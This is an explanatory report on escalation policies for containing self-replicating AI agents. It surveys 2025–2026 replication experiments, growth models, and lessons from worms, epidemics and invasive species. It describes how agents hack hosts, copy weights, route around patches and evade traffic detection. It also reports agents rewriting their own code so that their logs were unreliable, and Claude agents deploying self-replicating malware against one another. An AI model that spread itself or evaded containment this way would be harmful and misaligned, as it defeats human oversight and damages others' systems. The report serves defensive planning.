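# Escalation policies for containing self-replicating AI systems

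## What self-replicating AI systems are and what an escalation policy does

A self-replicating AI system is an AI agent that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. An escalation policy sets out in advance which evidence permits which response and who may order it. Responses range from monitoring a single machine more closely to shutting down networks, data centres or even power supplies. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when to move to a harsher response.

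Language models have already copied themselves in an experiment by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Planning has lagged behind, and in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

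Definitions of "loss of control" differ. Somani and colleagues use the term for any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The narrower definition is more useful for planning against catastrophe, but it would make a poor first trigger for escalation, because the easier responses will probably be gone by the time a situation meets it.

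### Agents, weights, copies and hosts

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions on computers over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. The model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They fit in a file, and whoever has them can run the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access.

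A copy is one running or stored instance of a self-replicating system, and a host is a computer on which a copy runs or could run. A dormant copy stays in storage until something starts it. Reid and colleagues count only a running agent as an instance. That makes sense for a company managing its own software, but a defender who counted that way could declare a network clean while the weights were still on a disk. Hosts can include household devices as well as servers. Anthropic has warned that small models could clone themselves onto smart TVs and household appliances, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

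*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows why the agent matters, and not just the model. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. The copy is exact, so there is no Darwinian evolution, unlike with weeds and viruses, whose offspring vary and are subject to selection. Even without mutation, an agent can change its approach in the middle of a run because of something it has just read.

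The definition covers any agent able to replicate itself, even if it never does so or does so with its operator's approval. Reid and colleagues reserve the term "rogue replication" for an agent that copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, so that a population keeps running without anyone's authorisation. A policy also has to cover the earlier period when defenders have seen an unexpected copy but don't yet know whether anyone approved it.

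### What has to be switched off

Defenders who see similar AI activity on many machines could be looking at any of four situations, and the remedy differs in each.

A system that copies its own weights to each host is the hardest kind to stop, because every host then has everything the system needs and no single company can shut them all down. Defenders have to remove it from every host, one owner at a time, and delete every stored copy. If the model is open-weight, someone could still download the original and start the system again.

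An agent that depends on a company's model service is far more exposed to shutdown. It spreads by copying its harness, some instructions and account credentials, while the model stays on the company's servers. The company can stop every copy at about the same moment by closing the account or withdrawing the model, but this only helps if it can tell the agent's requests from everyone else's and the agent has no other model to use. Identifying agents is also difficult. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identifiers and credentials to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer.

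The two situations can also overlap. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI installed working copies of Qwen, an open-weight model. Either company could have cut off its own model at any time, but doing so would not have affected the Qwen copies.

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and people can now write one that uses an AI model to choose its actions. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports on researchers who showed how such malware could take over decisions that human hackers have traditionally made. The researchers say their prototype could help the world prepare, according to *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). To stop a worm like this, defenders must remove the program from infected hosts and cut it off from its model, wherever that model runs. They must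 also look for the person who wrote it, who may soon release a new version.

In some incidents, many agents of one developer act together without copying any weights. This does not strictly meet the definition of self-replication, since the agents only start further agents on infrastructure the developer already runs. A policy still has to cover these incidents because they may look much the same to a victim. They should be easy to contain, because the developer has what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach" over all its agents. But Reid and colleagues also describe how that reach can fail. When someone terminates a supervising agent, the sub-agents it started can keep running unseen. The victim, who may notice the incident first, has no reach over the developer's machines.

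Any escalation policy should include an early step to identify whose model the system is using. If a company provides the model as a service, one phone call to that company might end the incident.

### What the policy contains

An escalation policy has steps, triggers, a statement of who has authority, and conditions for stepping down. A trigger is the observation or level of damage that moves the response to the next step. As a hypothetical example, a policy might allow the incident lead to ask network operators to block an unauthorised model's traffic if the same model turns up at two organisations. The block would stay until both organisations had searched their storage and found no copies of the model.

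Most of the template for an escalation policy comes from ordinary computer security. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that most incident response policies include guidelines for estimating severity and state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They distinguish escalation, which generally means more resources or time, from elevation, which brings in a higher level of management. Writing about AI tends to combine the two. Gruetzemacher, for example, requires approval from higher up for each harsher step.

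Some steps, such as circuit breakers, need no approval at the time. A circuit breaker is an automatic interruption that is prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the halt in stock trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers mainly for accidents in which systems interact too quickly for people to follow and an interruption ends the problem. Against a system that works to undermine control, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that stay in force until defenders have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them early lets the threat return.

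The distinction seems right for stepping down but too strict for the first response, because defenders will seldom know in the first few minutes whether they face an accident or an adversary. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software automatically quarantine malware or halt an infected container, whatever the cause, while leaving staff free to choose other measures by hand. The same policy can start containment quickly and automatically, then require slow, careful verification before ending it.

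All this should be settled beforehand because containment decisions are "much easier to make if there are predetermined strategies and procedures", according to NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the 2012 predecessor of the current guide. The same guide suggests that a caller who gets no answer try again, wait perhaps 15 minutes, and then go to the next level of management, repeating this until someone responds. A self-replicating system may spread to more hosts during each wait. Getting permission from outsiders takes even longer. Internet and cloud providers can act on a customer's behalf, but Nelson and colleagues advise writing that authority into the contract, which has to be done before an incident.

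A plan fixed in advance can also be wrong for the incident that occurs, and people may follow it anyway. This risk is more a reason to run exercises and leave some discretion to whoever is in charge than a reason to improvise.

### Three fields that already work in stages

Invasive species are plants and animals that people have moved outside their native range and that do harm there. Managers' standard picture of their spread is the invasion curve, an S-shaped line showing the affected area growing over time. In *The Invasion Curve*, Harvey and Mazzotti attach a goal to each stretch of it, with examples from Florida, and the goals get more modest the later people start. Before a species arrives, the goal is prevention, as with the puff adder, a venomous snake that traders import as a pet. Soon after arrival, eradication is possible, and crews have removed the giant African land snail from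 every known site. Once a population is established, as with the tegu lizard, the goal is containment. For the Burmese python, only long-term management remains, which means keeping numbers as low as feasible and protecting the most important places.

To control a disease that spreads between people, health workers find and isolate those who are infected, trace their contacts, and quarantine contacts who may be infected but don't show it yet. They can end an outbreak without catching every case if they keep the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one case causes, below one, so that each round of infection is smaller than the last. For AI systems, the equivalent is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before defenders remove it. Health authorities usually declare an outbreak over after a waiting period with no new cases, which allows time for hidden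 infections to appear.

Computer incident response deals with malicious software and with intruders who move from one machine to another. It succeeds when the affected machines are clean, the service is back, and the way in is closed. The 2012 NIST guide set out the familiar cycle of prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, and recover, followed by a review that informs the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues replaced it in 2025 with six broader functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), on the grounds that incidents used to be rare and over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. But they map the old phases onto the new functions, and the old sequence is still handier for thinking about a single incident.

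Computer security and invasive species management place containment and eradication in a different order, which can cause confusion. In computer security, containment comes first and gives responders time to eradicate the threat. On the invasion curve, managers turn to containment once eradication is no longer feasible. Even within invasive species management, *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (2020) found no clear, universally accepted definition of the term. For AI systems, it helps to distinguish three goals. Containment stops further spread without necessarily removing existing copies. Eradication removes every copy, including dormant ones. Suppression keeps the number of copies low indefinitely when eradication is not possible.

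*The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions* (Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the invasion curve to work on plants invading land, where managers can draw a boundary around the problem. In the sea and other connected waters, the curve's later goals are mostly unachievable, and only prevention has proved effective so far. People often discover a new marine species only after it has spread widely. A company's internal network has boundaries, a bit like a lake, but the open internet seems more like the sea, so a plan to move along the curve from one goal to the next may not work there.

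| | Invasive species | Outbreaks | Computer incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work that limits the cost | Finding the first population | Finding the first cases | Detecting the first affected hosts |
| Stopping the spread | Containing the core population | Isolation and quarantine | Disconnecting or blocking hosts |
| Grounds for ending the response | Surveys find no survivors | No new cases during a waiting period | Restored systems pass set checks |
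| Assumption to test: what spreads does not read the plan | Snails know nothing of the survey schedule | A virus cannot anticipate contact tracing | Malware follows rules its author wrote earlier |

That assumption has already failed in a limited way in computer security. NIST's 2012 guide describes a malicious program that contacts another machine at regular intervals. When staff disconnect the infected host, the contact fails, and the program may respond by overwriting or encrypting everything on the disk. The program's author anticipated the standard response, but did so before release, and the program could only follow that plan.

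Every copy of an AI agent can plan, so a copy could become an adaptive opponent, one that changes its behaviour in response to the defence or in anticipation of it. How far this happens will depend on the model and the case. A swarm of one developer's agents may have no tendency to resist, and the borrowed methods could then work much as they do on snails. A capable system that carries its own weights and has access to the web could be harder to contain, partly because it could read both NIST guides, which are free to download.

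## How AI agents copy themselves and what limits their spread

An AI agent needs several separate abilities to spread on its own, and in 2025 the leading models had only some of them. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test four groups of these abilities. An agent has to obtain resources such as computing power, get hold of a model's weights, set up a working copy on a new computer, and keep that copy running for a long time. UK AISI tested seven leading models and found that they were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on the computers they had obtained and to keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

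Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai got a more alarming result the same year. They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves, and 11 did so without human help, including some that could run on a personal computer. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because RepliBench also tested the harder steps before and after copying. The Fudan systems ran on the researchers' own machines and had access to their own weights, so they didn't need to steal them or break into another computer.

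METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, described in 2024 how self-copying agents might establish a lasting population. In its scenario, a model's weights get out, and the copies earn money, perhaps through fraud. They use the money to buy computing power and spread it across many hidden sites so that the authorities can't find all of it. The experiments of 2026 mostly tested a cheaper route, in which the agent takes over other people's computers instead of paying for computing power. According to Euronews (2026), METR, OpenAI and Anthropic all regard the ability to self-replicate as a danger signal, since people could find it more difficult to rein in an AI that spreads.

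### Breaking in and setting up a copy

In the May 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, closed models installed copies of Qwen. Each agent had to break into a vulnerable server, start a model there, and give it the same harness and instructions. The new copy could then attack the next server. Success rates varied widely.

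| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, even though it has less than a quarter of the parameters and runs on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Within twelve months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

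The 81% applies only to the first link in the chain. Claude can't access its own weights, so the second agent is a Qwen agent, and Qwen agents succeeded in at most a third of attempts. A chain that begins with a very capable closed model should therefore slow down after the first link. The copies could avoid this by continuing to use Claude, but then Anthropic could cut off their access.

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from its measured success rates and replication times. Under ideal conditions, one Claude agent leads to 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to the website Live in the Future. The number of copies would double about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the figure an upper bound, not a forecast. Outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to find vulnerable machines, work out which have enough computing power, and get past the intrusion prevention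 systems that Palisade left out.

### When copies make more copies

A longer experiment followed in June 2026. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built, mostly at the University of Toronto, around an open-weight model small enough for one data-centre GPU. They released it fifteen times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Nobody steered the worm after its release. On average, it took full control of 23.1 hosts and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in only two runs.

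Only 44% of the agent's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from faulty code written by the model. Repeated attempts made up for this. When one copy gave up on a host, another would try it later and often work out a different approach. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 69% of the time in two tries and 82% of the time in three. Real attempts aren't independent, because some hosts are hard for every copy. Still, a low success rate per attempt does little to protect a defender if the number of copies making attempts keeps growing.

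Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time, largely because of its harness. Earlier tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had found that even leading models often failed at this stage, because of missing software or differences between operating systems. Guan and colleagues ran into similar failures, then packaged the routine parts of installation into ready-made tools and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. So a developer who finds that a model can't replicate with a simple harness has learned little about what it could do with a better one.

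The worm spread slowly compared with conventional ones. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The number of infected hosts grew at a roughly constant rate, then more slowly as the worm ran out of easy targets. A network of 33 machines is too small for exponential growth to continue for long, so this curve is not a reliable guide to how the worm would spread on the open internet. Still, growth is not necessarily exponential just because every copy can make more copies.

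People can stop a conventional worm by patching the flaws its author chose in advance. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its approach separately for each machine, so if one flaw was patched, it could look for another way in. It could also use security notices published after its model was trained. On three extra hosts with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

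The worm also rewrote its own code a few times after failed attempts, although nobody had told it to improve itself, so the researchers couldn't rely on its logs. They checked each host directly to confirm that a copy was running there, and they put the controls that kept the worm inside the laboratory at a level of the system it couldn't reach. Defenders in a real incident would have to be just as careful about anything recorded on an infected machine.

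Later copies can do better than earlier ones even if the weights never change. Anthropic found this when it tested small models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The first generation managed the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations, which could read notes from the copies before them, managed it up to 84% of the time. Exact copies can't evolve as viruses do, but they can pass on what works through notes. A response designed around the first copies defenders catch may be out of date by the time they use it.

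### Weights, hardware and traffic

Memory is the first limit on where a system that carries its own weights can run. The weights take up roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At four bits each, a model with 26 billion parameters needs 13 gigabytes. According to Nolan, some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At four bits each, those would need more than 2,500 gigabytes, so models of that size have to run in data centres.

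In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at the other end of the range. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware can't work out how to use an unfamiliar device in this way.

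Anthropic tested the spread separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The models small enough to run on the cheap devices therefore can't yet do the whole job.

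Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small systems that carry their own weights may be able to replicate soon after. The forecast is an extrapolation, but it fits the Palisade results, in which a newer Qwen model beat one more than four times its size. Zhou and Freeman add that these small systems might spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

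A model split across 15 devices is only one copy, so it has to take over another 15 to make a second. It will probably stop running if one device drops out, unless the agent keeps spares or can quickly rearrange the pieces. Defenders might therefore be able to disable many copies by cleaning a fairly small share of the devices, but they would still have to find the rest later because pieces of the model would remain on them.

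Guan and colleagues' design gets around the hardware limit differently. Only five of their 33 machines counted as GPU hosts. On the other 28, a copy consisted of the harness alone and sent its requests to a model running on a GPU elsewhere, so even a cheap device could extend the worm's reach. If one GPU was overloaded or gone, the request went to another.

Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected hosts would not neutralise the worm. That seems too strong, because disconnecting every GPU host would leave the other copies with no model to call. This looks feasible in a company with five GPU machines, but the worm might also be using GPUs in other organisations. The main experiment can't show whether disconnecting the GPU hosts would work, because the researchers had too few GPUs and served all the copies from one shared pool. The pool may also have made the spread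 look faster than it would be for a worm that starts with a single GPU. When the researchers attached real GPUs in a separate test, the worm set up both the model and the harness in 22 of 32 attempts.

Copying weights also creates traffic that defenders might see. Critics of the Palisade experiment pointed to the noise from sending 100 gigabytes to each new host, according to The Slop, an AI-run news site that relayed their comments from *The Guardian*. Sending that much would take about 11 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection. It would take about 13 minutes on a company network running at one gigabit per second, although a sudden transfer of that size ought to stand out. But Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could instead download the weights again from a public site, which many people do every day for ordinary reasons. Hosts that use a model running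 elsewhere don't need the weights at all.

Money matters most for systems that rent their computing power, as in METR's scenario. They would compete with every legitimate customer, and the best open-weight models need a lot of expensive hardware. Guan and colleagues point out that a worm on hijacked machines adds hosts at no cost to whoever released it. But hijacked machines are less dependable, because their owners may notice that a computer is slow or that a GPU is busy at night, and wipe it. The worm therefore can't stop spreading and stay hidden, because it has to keep replacing the hosts it loses.

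### How serious the threat is

Most of the sceptics' objections concern the test networks. Palisade planted the weaknesses that its agents exploited. In the Toronto experiment, every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and the researchers installed no antivirus or other active defences. Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Slop reports a description of such test networks as "like soft jelly". It also reports that Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, is not worried by the Palisade paper.

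Nolan describes a more detailed case against Anthropic's report by Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also records critics' objection that the model controlling the worm ran elsewhere. Kurtzer concludes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

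Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself between cheap devices, and Anthropic agrees that small models can't yet complete the process. The missing passwords are a more serious problem for the forecast, because a model that matches GLM-5.2 on an open network might still fail on a locked one. This objection is weaker for household devices than for company servers. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report as calling such devices "cheap and typically poorly defended". A worm would also have to get from one home to another, and a trial on a single network of eight machines can't show how hard that is.

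The tests also made things easier for defenders. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, gave it no stolen access to commercial models, and used a model well short of the best available. They argue that these limits reflect their prototype and not the type of threat, which is a fair reason not to treat the results as a ceiling. However, neither they nor Palisade ran tests against an alert security team. A better model in a better-defended network could do better or worse than 62%.

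Some sceptics accept that a system might escape but doubt that it would get far, because it would be confined to neglected machines with poor hardware and security companies would constantly hunt it. This seems plausible for the first such systems, and it is a good reason not to assume that an escape leads straight to catastrophe. But a population can last a long time at the fringes, as the Burmese python has in Florida. Guan and colleagues also warn that surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had already cleaned. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release agents of their own to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Defenders would then have to keep suppressing the hostile agents indefinitely, without eradicating them.

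It is also unclear whether an agent would start copying itself without being told to. Palisade's test measured the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity to do so, as the news site The Decoder notes. Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread, and Anthropic gave its worm that task.

An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 offers some evidence on agents' propensity to use self-replication. Researchers ran three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and assigned each to convert the same shared program into a different programming language, so their goals conflicted. The agents ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. They were fighting over shared code, which is very different from trying to escape. But the result suggests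 that agents can turn to replication as a means to an ordinary goal, and a policy that only looks for agents planning to escape would miss such cases.

Criminals don't need a model with such a tendency, since they can instruct it to spread. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about this than about AI systems acting on their own. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly's comment that malware has copied itself for decades, but that using a language model on the infected machine to do it is new. O'Reilly knew of nobody who had done this outside a laboratory.

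Earlier worms give some idea of the damage that criminals or states could do. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide later that year, according to figures that Guan and colleagues cite. Both worms exploited a flaw that many organisations had left unpatched, though a patch had been available for months. A worm that can adapt to each machine could exploit more kinds of neglect.

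## The race between spread and response

Whether defenders can stop a self-replicating system depends mostly on how fast copies make more copies and how fast those copies disappear. A model with only these two rates leaves out a great deal, but it is enough to work out how many more copies a delay allows and when removal can succeed. Epidemiologists, ecologists and computer security researchers all use versions of this model.

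### Two rates and a ceiling

Let b be the copying rate, the average number of new copies that one copy makes per day. Let d be the removal rate, the fraction of copies that disappear per day. Removal includes ordinary losses, as when an owner reinstalls a computer without knowing what was on it. A population of N copies gains bN copies a day and loses dN, so it changes by (b − d)N. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

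N(t) = N₀ · exp((b − d)t)

where exp is the exponential function. If b is larger than d, the population doubles every 0.69/(b − d) days. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.3, that is about three and a half days. If d is larger, the population shrinks.

A copy lasts 1/d days on average and makes b new copies a day, so the reproduction number is b/d, or about 1.7 in this example. This number determines whether the population grows but not how quickly. If both rates were ten times higher, the reproduction number would be the same, but the population would double ten times as fast. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues call the reproduction number the strength of an outbreak and the growth rate its speed. They point out that influenza and HIV need different responses even where their reproduction numbers are similar, because influenza passes from person to person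 much faster.

Exponential growth also needs an unlimited supply of hosts. Suppose H hosts are vulnerable and N of them already run copies. Only a share 1 − N/H of copying attempts can then reach a free host, so the copying rate falls to b(1 − N/H). Growth slows as the hosts fill up, which gives an S-shaped curve like the invasion curve. If cleaned hosts remain vulnerable, the number of copies settles at H(1 − d/b), which is 400 with the rates above and 1,000 vulnerable hosts.

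This ceiling can mislead defenders. On a crowded network, copies waste many of their attempts to spread, so a moderate removal effort reduces their number quickly. But each host that defenders clean becomes a new target for the remaining copies, and the copying rate rises back towards b. If the team in the example raised d from 0.3 to 0.45, the population would fall from 400 to 100 and stay there. Eradication requires d to exceed b at every population size, even when few copies remain and they are probably hardest to find.

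Defenders can also lower b by repairing each host as they clean it. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, was stored only in a computer's memory, so a reboot removed it but left the flaw it had exploited. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

A similar threshold applies when a developer's agents start further agents on its own platform. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models each agent's requests to start others as a random process and finds that, if every agent makes ten requests, the platform must approve fewer than one in ten to keep the population contained. A platform that refuses 80% of requests would look strict but still allow two new agents for each existing one. Above the threshold, a developer can contain the population with a fixed limit on the total number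 of agents that can ever start. This is possible only on its own platform, since nobody can impose such a limit on hijacked computers.

### Dying out by chance

A system that copies itself faster than it disappears can still die out, because the first few copies may all vanish before they reproduce. Let q be the chance that this happens to one copy and all its descendants. The next event in the copy's life is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

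q = d/(b + d) + q² · b/(b + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the second applies when b exceeds d. If there are n copies at the start, the chance that all n lines die out is (d/b)ⁿ. Epidemiologists use the same estimate for a disease that has just arrived somewhere new, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* explains.

| Reproduction number (b/d) | Chance of dying out from 1 copy | Chance of dying out from 10 copies |
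|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | About one in a million |

With a reproduction number of 2, a single copy has an even chance of disappearing without any special effort. The chance that ten copies all disappear this way is about one in a thousand. Much of the value of an early response comes from acting before the population grows from one copy to ten.

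The formula assumes that all copies are alike. In many diseases a small share of patients cause most of the infections, according to Thompson and colleagues, and AI copies could be just as uneven. Suppose one copy in ten makes twenty new copies and the rest make none. The reproduction number is still 2, but 90% of copies leave no descendants. Defenders would see many incidents die out and then one grow very fast.

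Thompson and colleagues also insist that an outbreak that fades out by chance is fundamentally different from one that people have brought under control. Likewise, if an AI incident ends and nobody can say which measure ended it, a second escape of the same system could go differently.

### The same delay at two speeds

Suppose the number of copies doubles every 40 minutes, a little faster than the 53 minutes in Palisade's idealised simulation. If defenders take 12 hours to act and nothing removes any copies in the meantime, the population doubles 18 times, and one copy becomes about 262,000, provided there are enough hosts.

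The worm that Guan and colleagues tested in Toronto was far slower. It spread from 1 host to an average of 20.4 in seven days, an average doubling time of about 1.6 days. This probably understates its potential speed, because the network had only 33 machines and the worm was running out of targets. If it could have infected all 33, an S-shaped growth curve gives an initial doubling time of about 1.2 days. If the limit was closer to the 23 hosts it fully controlled, the initial doubling time is about one day. Neither correction is very reliable, since growth in the experiment was closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

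| | Doubling every 40 minutes | Doubling every 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during a one-hour delay | 2.8-fold | 2% |
| Growth during a 12-hour delay | 262,000-fold | 24% |
| Growth during a seven-day delay | Limited only by the supply of hosts | About 20-fold |
| Average life of a copy must stay below | 58 minutes | 2.3 days |

The last row follows from the condition that d must exceed b. A copy lasts 1/d on average and takes 1/b on average to make another, so the population shrinks only if 1/d is less than 1/b.

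At the faster speed, people can't make the first decision in time. A team that follows the standard advice to wait 15 minutes after each unanswered call would see the population almost triple after four calls. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the response software may disconnect without approval, and people can then decide what to do about the hosts it missed. At the slower speed, a team has time to meet, call the model's developer and get approval from senior managers, but it may not feel any urgency. Finding three copies on Monday and four on Tuesday may not seem like an emergency, yet at that rate there could be dozens by the following week.

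At the faster speed, the supply of hosts limits the damage but gives defenders little extra time. Copies would be running on half of the suitable hosts after about nine hours if there were 10,000 hosts, and after about eleven if there were 100,000. Defenders also gain little time by tolerating a larger population before they act. Accepting a thousand times as many copies allows ten more doublings, which take less than seven hours at the faster speed and 16 days at the slower one.

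The number of copies depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so halving either has the same effect. In the 12-hour example, either change reduces the number of copies from 262,000 to 512. A crude measure that slows copying, such as a limit on how much data each machine may send, can therefore be useful even if it removes no copies, because it gives people more time to decide.

Simulations of disease outbreaks also favour acting early. *An approach to and web-based tool for infectious disease outbreak intervention analysis* found that when a control measure started affected the outcome more than how effective it was. But an early start helps only if the measure is strong enough to affect the outbreak. Measles spreads very readily, and most of the simulated measles outbreaks went much the same way whatever the measure and whenever it began.

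### Code Red and Slammer

Real worms have matched the faster of these speeds and well exceeded it. On 19 July 2001, a corrected version of Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. The version released a week earlier spread slowly because a bug made every copy try the same list of addresses, so copies kept going back to machines that earlier ones had already tried.

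In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the S-shaped curve to the July outbreak. Ignoring removal, they found that each infected server initially compromised about 1.8 others per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. A later estimate put it at 37 minutes. The simple model described the outbreak well, although it assumed that every infected machine was equally fast and chose its targets at random.

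Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight. When it started again on 1 August, it spread at a rate of only about 0.7 per hour, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime. But Moore and colleagues measured patching directly, by probing 10,000 of the previously infected hosts each day, and found that the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. The share was only 32% when the worm came back, and it climbed to 64% after that. The survey seems more trustworthy than an inference from a fitted curve, and it suggests that voluntary patching is far too slow to affect an outbreak that lasts hours.

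The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for people to intervene. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, counts at least 75,000 infected hosts. Many network operators reacted within an hour, but by then almost every susceptible machine was infected. Growth slowed after about three minutes only because Slammer's own traffic was clogging the networks it needed to spread.

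An AI system that carries its own weights can't spread as fast as Slammer did. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, while a fairly small language model takes up 13 gigabytes, about 32 million times as much. Copies without weights are smaller, but they still have to reason about each target, and the Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for every machine. Code Red therefore seems a better guide than Slammer to the speeds defenders should prepare for in the near future, though faster models and hardware will shorten the time per target.

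Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms too fast for any human response. They also warned about slow worms that would spread only when computers contacted each other for ordinary reasons. Such a worm would produce almost no unusual traffic, and they argued that it could quietly reach 10 million hosts. Defenders would have had weeks to stop it but would not have known it was spreading.

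### Copying before the first symptom

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, looked to the timing of symptoms to explain why health workers stopped SARS in 2003 but have never stopped pandemic influenza in the same way. Health workers usually isolate people once they look ill, so isolation can't prevent earlier infections. The paper uses θ (theta) for the share of all transmission that comes from people without symptoms. If R is the reproduction number without any control measures, each patient infects an average of Rθ others before anyone has a reason to act. Even perfect isolation can therefore stop an outbreak only if Rθ is below one, or θ < 1/R.

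| Disease | Reproduction number without control | Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) | Prospects for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Below 20% | Isolation plus contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | Very difficult even with both |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | Both would have done little early on |

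HIV spreads less readily than smallpox outside high-risk groups, but it is much harder to control by these means because people pass it on for years before they fall ill. The 2003 SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus differ in a similar way. Thompson and colleagues name transmission without symptoms as a key reason the COVID-19 virus is still circulating.

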